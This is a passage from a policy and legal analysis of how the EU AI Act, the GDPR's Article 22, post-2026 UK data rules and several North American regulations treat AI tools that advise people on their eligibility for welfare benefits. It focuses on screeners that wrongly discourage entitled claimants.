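There is a good argument for the lawmakers' choice. A vacancy usually goes to one person, so if an advertisement reaches only young men, one of them gets the job and an older woman cannot get it later. Most benefits go to everyone who is entitled and claims, so inviting one pensioner to claim takes nothing from another. A pensioner who gets no invitation can still claim next year, though she may lose the earlier payments. This is a reason to worry less about tool D than about job advertisements. The argument fails for social housing and home care, where there is not enough for everyone and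 early applicants may do better.

An authority saves money whenever an entitled person does not claim, so its duty to inform people is a less convincing reason to trust it more than an employer. Super's account of American welfare offices describes agencies that discourage people with appointments and paperwork.

The European Commission gives two main reasons for being strict about recruitment. Recruitment is the principal way into the labour market, and employers have more power and information than candidates. Similarly, people get most benefits by applying, and a benefits authority knows its own rules far better than someone deciding whether to apply. Recital 58 describes people who apply for or receive benefits as typically dependent on those benefits, which goes further than anything the Commission writes about job candidates.

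The point about scarcity does not help with tool B either. When a screener wrongly tells an entitled person that she does not qualify, she goes without the money and nobody else gets it. Similarly, a qualified nurse would lose a chance of work if a hospital's online quiz wrongly told her not to apply. The Commission counts pre-application screening as part of recruitment, so the hospital's quiz would very probably be high-risk. The council's screener would be high-risk only on the broad reading of "evaluate the eligibility".

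## How a tool's supplier, stated purpose and exemptions affect its tier

Even if a court decided that a benefits screener evaluates eligibility, the screener would not automatically be high-risk. The tier also depends on who runs the tool, what its provider says it is for, and whether it does only a minor task that the AI Act exempts. A provider has to answer up to four questions, in this order:

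1. Is the tool an AI system in the Act's sense?
2. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
3. If so, does it profile people? If it does, it is high-risk.
4. If it does not, does it do only one of four kinds of minor task? If so, it is exempt. Otherwise it is high-risk.

The Act probably does not cover benefits calculators that only run rules their programmers wrote by hand, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. The European Commission accepts that some software for automated decisions falls outside the Act because it does not meet this definition. These calculators can still wrongly advise eligible people not to apply if their programmers forget an exception, but anyone who can read the rules can find the omission.

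### Tools that no public authority runs

Point 5(a) covers charities and firms only when they act "on behalf of" a public authority. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, they do so if the authority delegates the work to them or asks them to support it in specific cases. They do not if they act voluntarily or because a law obliges them to. For example, the Commission says an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is not acting on behalf of the police.

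Tool E, the private screener, is therefore outside point 5(a) if a charity builds it on its own initiative, even if it makes the same mistakes as a council's screener and has more users. If the council hires the charity to run the council's screener, the charity acts on the council's behalf, and the tool is high-risk on the broad reading of "evaluate the eligibility".

Many arrangements fall in between. A council may give a charity a yearly grant, part of which pays for a calculator, and link to the calculator from its own website. In Belgium, trade unions pay unemployment benefit to their members, and a union might offer them a screener too. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, the trade association for business software companies, asked for objective criteria, such as a formal delegation or a mandate in statute, and for confirmation that holding a government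 contract is not enough by itself. Formal criteria would give small charities certainty, but a council could then keep a screener out of the high-risk tier by paying for it without formally delegating anything.

The Commission says the words "on behalf of" are meant to prevent evasion, since the risk to people's rights is the same when a contractor does the authority's work. But a woman with £18,000 in savings loses just as much money when the wrong answer comes from a charity acting alone. A better reason for regulating the charity less strictly is that it cannot refuse her claim and has no benefits budget to protect. The high-risk duties might also lead it to withdraw its benefits calculator.

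### What the provider says the tool is for

Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the Act, with the July 2026 changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is likely use of the system outside its intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of such misuse, but misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

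Stated purpose matters most for tool A, the general chatbot, when a user types in her savings and gets a personal verdict on her eligibility. If the council has consistently presented the chatbot as a source of general information and built it to avoid personal verdicts, an occasional verdict doesn't change its purpose. But if the council's posters invite residents to "ask whether you can get Housing Benefit", evaluating eligibility is arguably part of the purpose. The Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. GOV.UK Chat's disclaimer about advice would count in the EU if everything else the government published about the chatbot agreed with it.

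The safest course for a cautious council is to have its chatbot explain the savings limit without applying it to anyone. That could make the chatbot worse. The models in Vals AI's tests did better when they could hold a conversation, and a chatbot that never asks about Pension Credit cannot correct the woman's mistake.

### General-purpose assistants

Tool F, the general-purpose assistant, is harder to classify because its provider offers it for almost any use. The Commission proposes treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its purpose would then include those uses. This applies in particular where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The proposal would give foreseeability more weight than the Act's definition of intended purpose does.

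BSA argues that this approach would effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems. It wants the Commission to take account of limits providers set in contracts and usage policies, and give examples of sufficient limits. BSA would place the duties on whoever puts a general system to a high-risk use, because the original provider may not be able to see what its customers do with it.

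The Commission's rule would do little for someone who asks an assistant about her own benefits, because point 5(a) covers only evaluations by or for a public authority. A provider could stay clear of point 5(a) by forbidding official benefits work in all its materials, and its assistant could still answer pensioners' questions. If the provider did not forbid that work, the assistant would be high-risk because an official might use it to assess claims, but the duties might still not extend to a pensioner's question. When a credit-scoring system has several purposes, the Commission limits the compliance check to the high-risk one, and the same approach here would leave out private use.

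BSA's alternative has a similar gap. Under the Act, a person who uses AI for personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer. When the woman asks an assistant at home, there is no business or authority between her and the AI company that could take on the duties.

The July amendments also affect who would supervise such a tool. Under Recital 31, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise tool F, while a national authority would supervise a council's screener, even if both ran on the same model.

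### When a council becomes the provider

A council could also turn tool F into tool B by giving a general-purpose assistant the benefit rules and instructing it to tell residents whether they qualify. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The council would have to handle risk management, testing and documentation, and the AI company would no longer be the provider of that system. A council that buys a high-risk screener and puts its own name on it also becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.

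The AI company normally has to help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. An AI company that excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids the high-risk duties and owes no help to a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer may be a small council that has never tested a language model and now has to do so without the documentation.

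### The four exempt kinds of task

Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it does only one of four kinds of task. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

| Kind of task | Example that could be exempt | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Ranking documents or marking them "less useful" |
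| Improving finished human work | Polishing the wording of an assessment that a person has completed | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed eligibility assessments for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions that may apply | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

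The Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot that tells an official the applicant's age can be exempt if the official reviews the information and does not rely on the chatbot alone. The chatbot is high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility. Software that summarises medical reports can be exempt if the official must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

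Under Recital 53, a system is exempt if it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision. Lawyers call such an effect material influence. Here it means influence on the decision about a claim, not on whether someone makes one. A council could therefore argue that its screener has no material influence because no official sees the result.

That argument is correct, but it is not enough to win the exemption. The Commission treats the four conditions as a complete list and does not separately assess whether a system is risky. The council would have to show that its screener meets one of them, and the only plausible one is preparation. Although a screener seems to fit the Commission's description of preparatory tasks as ones that come before the assessment, the Commission's examples, such as indexing, searching and linking, organise material without judging it. The Commission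 also excludes any system that evaluates the specific case. The council needs the exemption only if its screener evaluates eligibility, and a system that does so is carrying out the assessment rather than preparing for it.

### Profiling removes the exemption

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, whatever its task. The Act takes its definition from EU data protection law, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, behaviour or economic situation. The Commission adds that the evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

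Tool D, the model that selects whom to invite, is a clear case if it uses tax and pension records to predict who qualifies. Tool B assesses a person's economic situation when it infers from her savings and rent that she probably does not qualify. A council might argue that nobody can identify her if she enters figures without her name. That argument could hold for a screener that stores nothing, but not for one that asks people to log in.

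The Commission puts its example of a system that matches people with support services outside Annex III altogether, so it doesn't matter whether that system profiles people. The Commission might still have mentioned anonymised data in the example because profiling requires personal data.

The exemption is therefore of almost no use to advisory tools. The table combines the exemption with the conditions on supplier and purpose, using the broad reading of "evaluate the eligibility".

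| Tool | Is the use in Annex III? | Can the exemption help? |
|---|---|---|
| A: general chatbot | No, if the council consistently limits it to general information | It isn't needed |
| B: official screener | Yes | No, unless its data are truly anonymous, and even then it would hardly count as preparatory |
| C: matching and pre-filling | Yes, if it checks conditions | No, if it judges people's circumstances from personal data |
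| D: model that selects whom to invite | Yes, if it estimates eligibility | No |
| E: private screener | Only if an authority delegates the work | No, for the same reasons as B |
| F: general-purpose assistant | Not for a person's own questions, but yes if the provider leaves official use open | Very unlikely, because its tasks are not narrow |

### Why adding a human does not change the tier

According to the Commission, having a person make the final decision does not affect whether a use is in Annex III, because human review does not change what the system is for. Providers of high-risk systems often stress that a person decides, but these systems must have human oversight anyway. A human role can help only as evidence for the exemption, by showing that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by requiring someone to check the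 output.

The trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles supports this caution, because incorrect suggestions made the caseworkers' answers worse even though they could reject the suggestions. With tool B, the only person who reviews the advice is the person asking for it.

### Who checks the provider's classification

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Before release, it must document the system's intended purpose, why the use falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must show this assessment to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. Recital 22 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that in July 2026 lawmakers kept the registration but simplified it to cut costs. The authorities can re-examine a classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified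 a system to avoid the rules.

The duties to document and register an exempt system apply only if its use is in Annex III. A council that uses AI to translate claim forms and relies on the exemption must document and register the software. It has no equivalent duty for a general chatbot that discourages people from claiming, because the chatbot's use is not in Annex III and so needs no exemption. Someone searching the database for AI in the benefits system would find the translation software but not the chatbot.

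Industry finds the exemption too narrow and too uncertain. BSA wants objective thresholds for material influence that would exclude tools that summarise documents or whose output needs substantial human interpretation. It also wants a transition period in which authorities would not treat honest mistakes as evasion, which seems reasonable for a test this new.

Another BSA proposal, which would matter more for benefits, is to count software as procedural if it sorts material by criteria a human has set in advance. BSA's example is software that checks whether job applicants have the experience a recruiter asked for. Most benefit conditions are also criteria that humans set in advance, so the same reasoning could make much of the official evaluation of claims procedural. The exemption would then no longer be narrow, although the rule on profiling would still apply to many of these systems.

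Civil society groups worry about the opposite error, that high-risk systems will escape the strict rules. In September 2023, during negotiations on the Act, more than a hundred organisations called on lawmakers to drop the exemption because it would let developers decide whether those rules applied to them. Both sides have a point, because classification is difficult even for people with no reason to cheat. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, tried to classify 106 company AI systems under the proposed Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The Commission's examples should reduce the unclear share, though not for benefits screeners.

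### What the high-risk tier would require of a screener

If tool B is high-risk, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Reporting that its answers are good on average would not be enough, and the provider would have a reason to set a maximum rate of false negative advice. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and the effect on vulnerable groups.

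The council, as deployer, must monitor the screener, register its use of the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Keeping logs may be the most useful duty for people who never apply, because they leave no claim file. If the logs recorded questions and answers, an auditor could sample the people the screener turned away and check how many were entitled.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the supervising authority. The affected groups are not limited to applicants, so a council should include people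 who might wrongly decide not to apply. Since July 2026 it may refer to its data protection assessment for matters already covered there, but this could leave out the risk to those people if that assessment looked only at privacy.

The duty in Article 26(11) also fits advisory tools poorly. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Someone using a benefits screener already knows that they are using one, and would not learn from the notice that its answer might be wrong.

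The duty could do more for people whom tool D passes over. Choosing whom to invite is a decision about people, so the authority would arguably have to inform everyone the model assessed, not just those it picked. BSA complains that a business recruiting staff might similarly have to tell everyone on a job platform that it used an AI tool and that the tool had not picked them. That would be a nuisance for a recruiter, but it might be a good thing for a benefits authority, because a letter explaining that a model had looked for people entitled to Pension Credit, and that the recipient could still claim, would serve much the same purpose as an invitation.

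Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The woman who used tool B probably has no such right, because the decision not to claim was hers and not the council's. Someone whom tool D passed over has a better argument, because the authority did choose whom to invite. But they would have to show that not being invited affected them significantly, and without a notice they would not know to ask for an explanation. Data protection law has a similar limit on automated decisions, which the next section covers.

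### What remains outside the high-risk tier

Two rules can still apply to tools outside the high-risk tier. Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The notice need not say that the tool can make mistakes, that the benefit rules have exceptions, or that the person can still claim. This duty doesn't cover Tool D, which does not interact with the people it assesses. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, but the marking does not help a reader judge whether the advice is right.

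Article 5 bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Losing several thousand pounds a year could well be significant harm to a pensioner on a low income. The bans would apply to an authority that deliberately tuned its screener to discourage poor claimants and save money, but an honest mistake about savings is neither purposeful deception nor, on an ordinary reading, exploitation. Proving deliberate tuning would be hard without the logs and documents that only the high-risk tier requires.

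### When the duties start

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties but not the existing bans or most transparency duties, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

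| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated text by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

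The Act's articles on registration and explanations have not been postponed, but both depend on the classification rules, which have been postponed, so they will probably have no practical effect on benefits tools before December 2027.

A system already in use on 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off in the Act was still 2 August 2026 when the Commission published its draft in May. BSA asked for the later date, and the amended Act now has it. Under Recital 39, the exception covers the type and model of a system, not each copy, so a company that supplies its screener to one town in November 2027 can later supply the same design to others without meeting those duties.

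The exception for older systems ends on 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The sentence that sets this date mentions public authorities but not those who act on their behalf. On a literal reading, a contractor's older screening tool might stay exempt as long as its design did not change significantly. A court might well reject that reading because it would reward outsourcing.

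It is also unclear what counts as a significant change for a tool that runs on someone else's language model. Replacing the model altogether very likely would. But Simpson and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can also change while its name and version stay the same, and a council might not notice such a change. If a council launches a screener in 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the screener won't have to comply with the high-risk rules until more than two and a half years after they begin.

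## How European data protection law decides what counts as an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018, so even a screener whose high-risk duties under the AI Act can wait until 2030 must already comply with it. It binds charities and firms as well as public authorities. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A benefits screener falls under Article 22 only if telling someone she probably does not qualify counts as a decision.

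### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies when three elements are present together:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data, which includes profiling.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review" for a decision not to count as "solely" automated. If an official approves every score without looking at the file, the decision still falls under Article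 22.

The authorities read the article as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data, which matters for disability benefits.

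Article 22 would clearly apply if a council's software refused a Housing Benefit claim by itself. Whether it applies is much less clear when the software tells the 71-year-old woman that she probably does not qualify and she then gives up on claiming.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision.

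The Court ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It held that the word "decision" covers acts that affect a person in various ways, including the calculation of a score. The calculation is automated because it is profiling. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

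The Court also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The lender would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how the score worked. The agency, which did know, would owe the applicant nothing. The Court therefore refused to treat the score as only preparation for somebody else's decision. The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks is a separate test, so a provider who relies on it could still fall under Article 22.

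### What an explanation has to contain

Anyone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency owed her an explanation, and she was trying to enforce that ruling.

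According to the Court, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the organisation's interests against hers. Rijo reports that another Austrian ruling, in May 2025, applied this guidance and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

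Suppose the woman had the same right against the council's screener. The council could tell her that the answer would have been different if she had less than £16,000 in savings. This would correctly describe what the software did, but it would mislead her again, because the software had overlooked the exemption for people on Pension Credit. An explanation of the procedure would still help an adviser, who could see that the screener never asked about Pension Credit.

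### When the person acts on the output herself

In both cases a company acted on the score and the customer bore the consequences. A benefits screener gives its result to the person it assesses, who then decides whether to apply.

The argument for extending the SCHUFA ruling to screeners starts from the Court's focus on what settled the outcome in practice. The Court gave little weight to the fact that somebody else formally decided. If most people who get a "no" from a screener give up, the "no" settles the outcome for them. The gap in protection is arguably wider than in SCHUFA, because a refused borrower knows about the refusal and can ask why, whereas the woman receives no refusal. The council knows how its screener works but does not have to explain it to her unless the output counts as a decision.

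The main argument against treating the advice as an automated decision is that the woman herself chooses whether to claim. Article 22 protects people from being "subject to" a decision, and it is odd to call someone subject to her own choice. The history of the rule supports this. France's 1978 data protection law, an early forerunner, barred courts from basing certain rulings solely on automated processing, and a judge has power over the people in court. The woman can also overcome a wrong answer by claiming anyway, because the council must then decide her claim properly.

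The SCHUFA test would also be hard to apply to benefits screeners, because it depends on how strongly somebody draws on the score. A credit agency can find that out from its clients, but a charity launching a screener cannot know in advance how many visitors will believe it. The same tool might fall under Article 22 only in towns where people trust the council. A wide reading of the article could cover symptom checkers, pension calculators and many other self-help tools, which would then need a law, a contract or explicit consent.

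The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, since a screener could ask for consent on its first page. Consent to a public authority is often suspect because people feel they cannot refuse, but nobody has to use a screener. The council would also have to let people ask for a human check. If 100 of every 1,000 people who got a "no" asked for a 15-minute check, those checks would take 25 hours of staff time.

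### The comparison with targeted advertising

Advertising is the best test of whether a person's own choice breaks the link between an automated decision and its effect, because an advertisement works only if someone responds to it. Rijo explains that Article 22 does not apply to most advertising. In their guidelines, the data protection authorities give the example of a fashion advertisement aimed at women of a certain age in the Brussels region, and do not regard its effect as significant.

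But the guidelines allow for exceptions. They mention people in financial difficulty who regularly see advertisements for high-interest loans, and who may sign up and fall further into debt. The authorities think this effect can be significant even though those people choose to borrow. Elsewhere the guidelines describe a significant effect as one that can seriously affect a person's "circumstances, behaviour or choices". So in the regulators' view, a harm can count even when it results from the person's own decision.

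That answers only half of the objection. In the loan example, someone other than the borrower made a decision, because the company chose whom to target. Here, the woman went to the screener and asked. For Article 22 to cover the screener, a court would have to accept that answering "you probably do not qualify" is a decision by the council. The SCHUFA ruling makes this possible, because calculating a score was enough in that case, but the Court could connect that score to a lender's refusal.

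### Tools B, D and E

| Tool | Is there a decision? | Is the effect significant? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: official screener | Doubtful, because the council settles nothing | Yes, for someone who would otherwise have claimed | Probably outside Article 22, but open to argument |
| D: model that selects whom to invite | Yes, the authority chooses whom to contact | Doubtful for one missed letter | Probably outside, unless the invitation is the only realistic route |
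| E: private screener | Doubtful, as for B | Same as B | Same as B |

All three run without human involvement, assuming that nobody at the authority reviews tool D's list before the letters go out.

By a rough calculation, a household could lose much more from tool B than from tool D. Among the Pennsylvania pensioners, a letter raised enrolment by about 5 percentage points, and an offer of personal help raised it by 12. If the effects were the same for Housing Benefit worth £3,700 a year, a household that tool D passed over would lose an average of £185 a year by missing the letter, or £444 by missing the offer of help. Someone who was about to claim when tool B advised against it, and who had a 70% chance of believing it, would lose an average of £2,590 a year. The 70% is only the illustrative figure used earlier for a screener's influence.

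Tool D has a greater effect if the invitation is for something scarce. If an authority offered a limited number of home-care places only to people its model selected, not being selected would be close to a refusal, and Article 22 would very probably apply.

Article 22 and the AI Act differ most on Tool E. Point 5(a) of Annex III leaves out a charity that acts on its own initiative, but Article 22 has no such exclusion, and SCHUFA is itself a private company. Any court that extended Article 22 to the council's screener would also extend it to the charity's. The charity would also be in SCHUFA's position if it passed its results to the council and officials relied on them heavily when deciding claims.

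### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. This is separate from the omnibus on AI that postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take them under certain conditions. It also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

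In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment, credit and access to services. The Commission defends the change on grounds of legal certainty, and it has a point about the contract exception. A human could in principle take almost any decision that software takes, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply.

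The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, went back and forth:

- In February 2026 the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dropped the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
- In April the change returned in a milder form. An explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the ban and the right, and moves the looser reading of the contract exception into a recital.
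- The May draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), kept that approach. Its recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one.

People who wanted reform were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that much of the reform moved into recitals, which can influence how courts read a law but, unlike its articles, are not binding.

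Ambassadors had a negotiating mandate on their agenda for 26 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but governments did not agree a position until October. The Council announced it on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can begin only after that.

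The February date may be optimistic. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament paused its talks after a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force as of December 2026.

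The outcome of this dispute matters little for benefits tools, because the dispute is mostly about the contract exception and a state benefit is not a contract. Neither the Commission's wording nor these drafts redefined "decision" or "similarly significant", so the courts would still have to settle the question about screeners.

### The British rules since February 2026

The woman's council is English, so UK law governs its chatbot. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU's Article 22 bans them with exceptions. The stricter approach still applies in the UK to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

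Under Article 22A, a "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, which repeats the EU wording. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The new wording puts the regulators' guidance about token reviews into statute.

A council would have a weak argument if it claimed that a screener always has meaningful human involvement because the person using it reads the answer and decides what to do. EU regulators expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the user has no way of checking the rules that the screener applied.

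If the screener's answer counted as a significant decision, the council could keep using it without asking for consent. It would have to tell the woman about the decision and let her respond, contest it and reach a human. British courts might be more willing than the EU's Court of Justice to interpret "decision" broadly, since doing so would add safeguards to useful tools without banning them. They may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

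Article 22D lets ministers make regulations stating which kinds of decision have a similarly significant effect and what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to bring official eligibility screeners under the rules, or to keep them out, without a new Act of Parliament. But a regulation that listed screeners would settle only whether their effect is significant enough, and a council could still argue that its screener takes no decision.

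### Duties that apply without a decision

Most of the GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whether or not Article 22 applies, so it covers tool D and every screener except perhaps an anonymous one. The Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, which would have made that exception easier to claim. But White reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data.

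The ordinary duties add the most protection for people affected by tool D. An authority that gets people's records from another body must tell them what it is doing with the data, including any profiling, unless an exception applies, such as when telling them would take disproportionate effort or a law expressly provides for the transfer. People can also object to profiling that an authority carries out as a public task, though someone who objects to tool D may miss an invitation as a result. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data, so a household that the model did not select could find out that it had a low score.

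The Digital Omnibus may reduce some of these duties. The Commission wants to excuse organisations from sending privacy notices in simple, low-risk relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client. Under the Council's May draft, this exemption should not extend to relations with public authorities, so a local council would still have to give notice. A small charity that runs its own screener might try to use the exemption, but it would struggle to present eligibility testing as simple processing.

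An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The GDPR specifically requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. This rule does not include the word "solely", so it applies even if a human reviews the result. Even if tool B takes no decision, it could still meet the general test of high risk because its users are often poor, old or ill. A council that lists wrongful discouragement among the risks would then have to say how it will reduce that risk. The Council's May draft would replace the national lists of processing that needs an assessment with a single EU list, which could name benefits screeners.

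The broader principle of fairness, as regulators understand it, rules out handling people's data in ways that mislead or unjustifiably harm them. A screener that displays "you probably do not qualify" and hides that the person can still claim is open to criticism on that ground, whether or not it takes a decision.

The duty to keep personal data accurate seems to fit false negative advice best. It clearly covers the inputs, so an authority must not let tool D rely on a salary from a job that ended last year, but it is less clear whether it covers the verdict. In *YS and Others*, a 2014 case about residence permits, the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application is not itself personal data, even though the facts in it are. A council could argue the same about its screener's conclusion. Three years later, in *Nowak*, the Court treated an examiner's comments on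 a candidate's script as personal data, which supports the opposite view. The duty also doesn't cover tool A when it only states the savings limit, even if the woman loses out by believing it, because the statement contains nothing about her.

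## How North American rules treat recommendations

Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply if a person genuinely reviews the software's output before deciding, although the SCHUFA ruling extends it to scores that someone else relies on heavily. Several rules in Canada and the United States go further and cover software that only recommends an outcome. They differ on how much influence a recommendation must have, and almost all of them assume that an official or a company makes a decision, which did not happen in the case of the woman who gave up on Housing Benefit after reading the chatbot's answer.

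### Five rules and their dates

The oldest of these rules is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019 and binds most federal departments. The government updated it in June 2025, and older systems had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to the consultancy Button.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The memorandum aims to remove bureaucratic barriers to using AI but requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

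Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, was the American law most similar to the EU's AI Act. It would have imposed duties for high-risk systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in one. It will never take effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the high-risk category and applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

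Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains no such condition. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), though Skadden (2025) had earlier given April 2027. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

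| Rule | How much influence is enough | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Assisting an official's judgment | Most federal departments | In force |
| M-25-21 | Being "a principal basis" for a decision or action | US federal agencies | Issued April 2025 |
| Colorado | Being more than a trivial factor and affecting the outcome | Those "doing business in Colorado" | Starts 1 January 2027 |
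| California | Replacing or substantially replacing human decision-making | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York City | Substantially assisting or replacing an employer's discretion | Employers and employment agencies | In force |

### How much influence is enough

Suppose software marks a benefit claim "probably ineligible". An official sees the mark, reads the file and refuses the claim.

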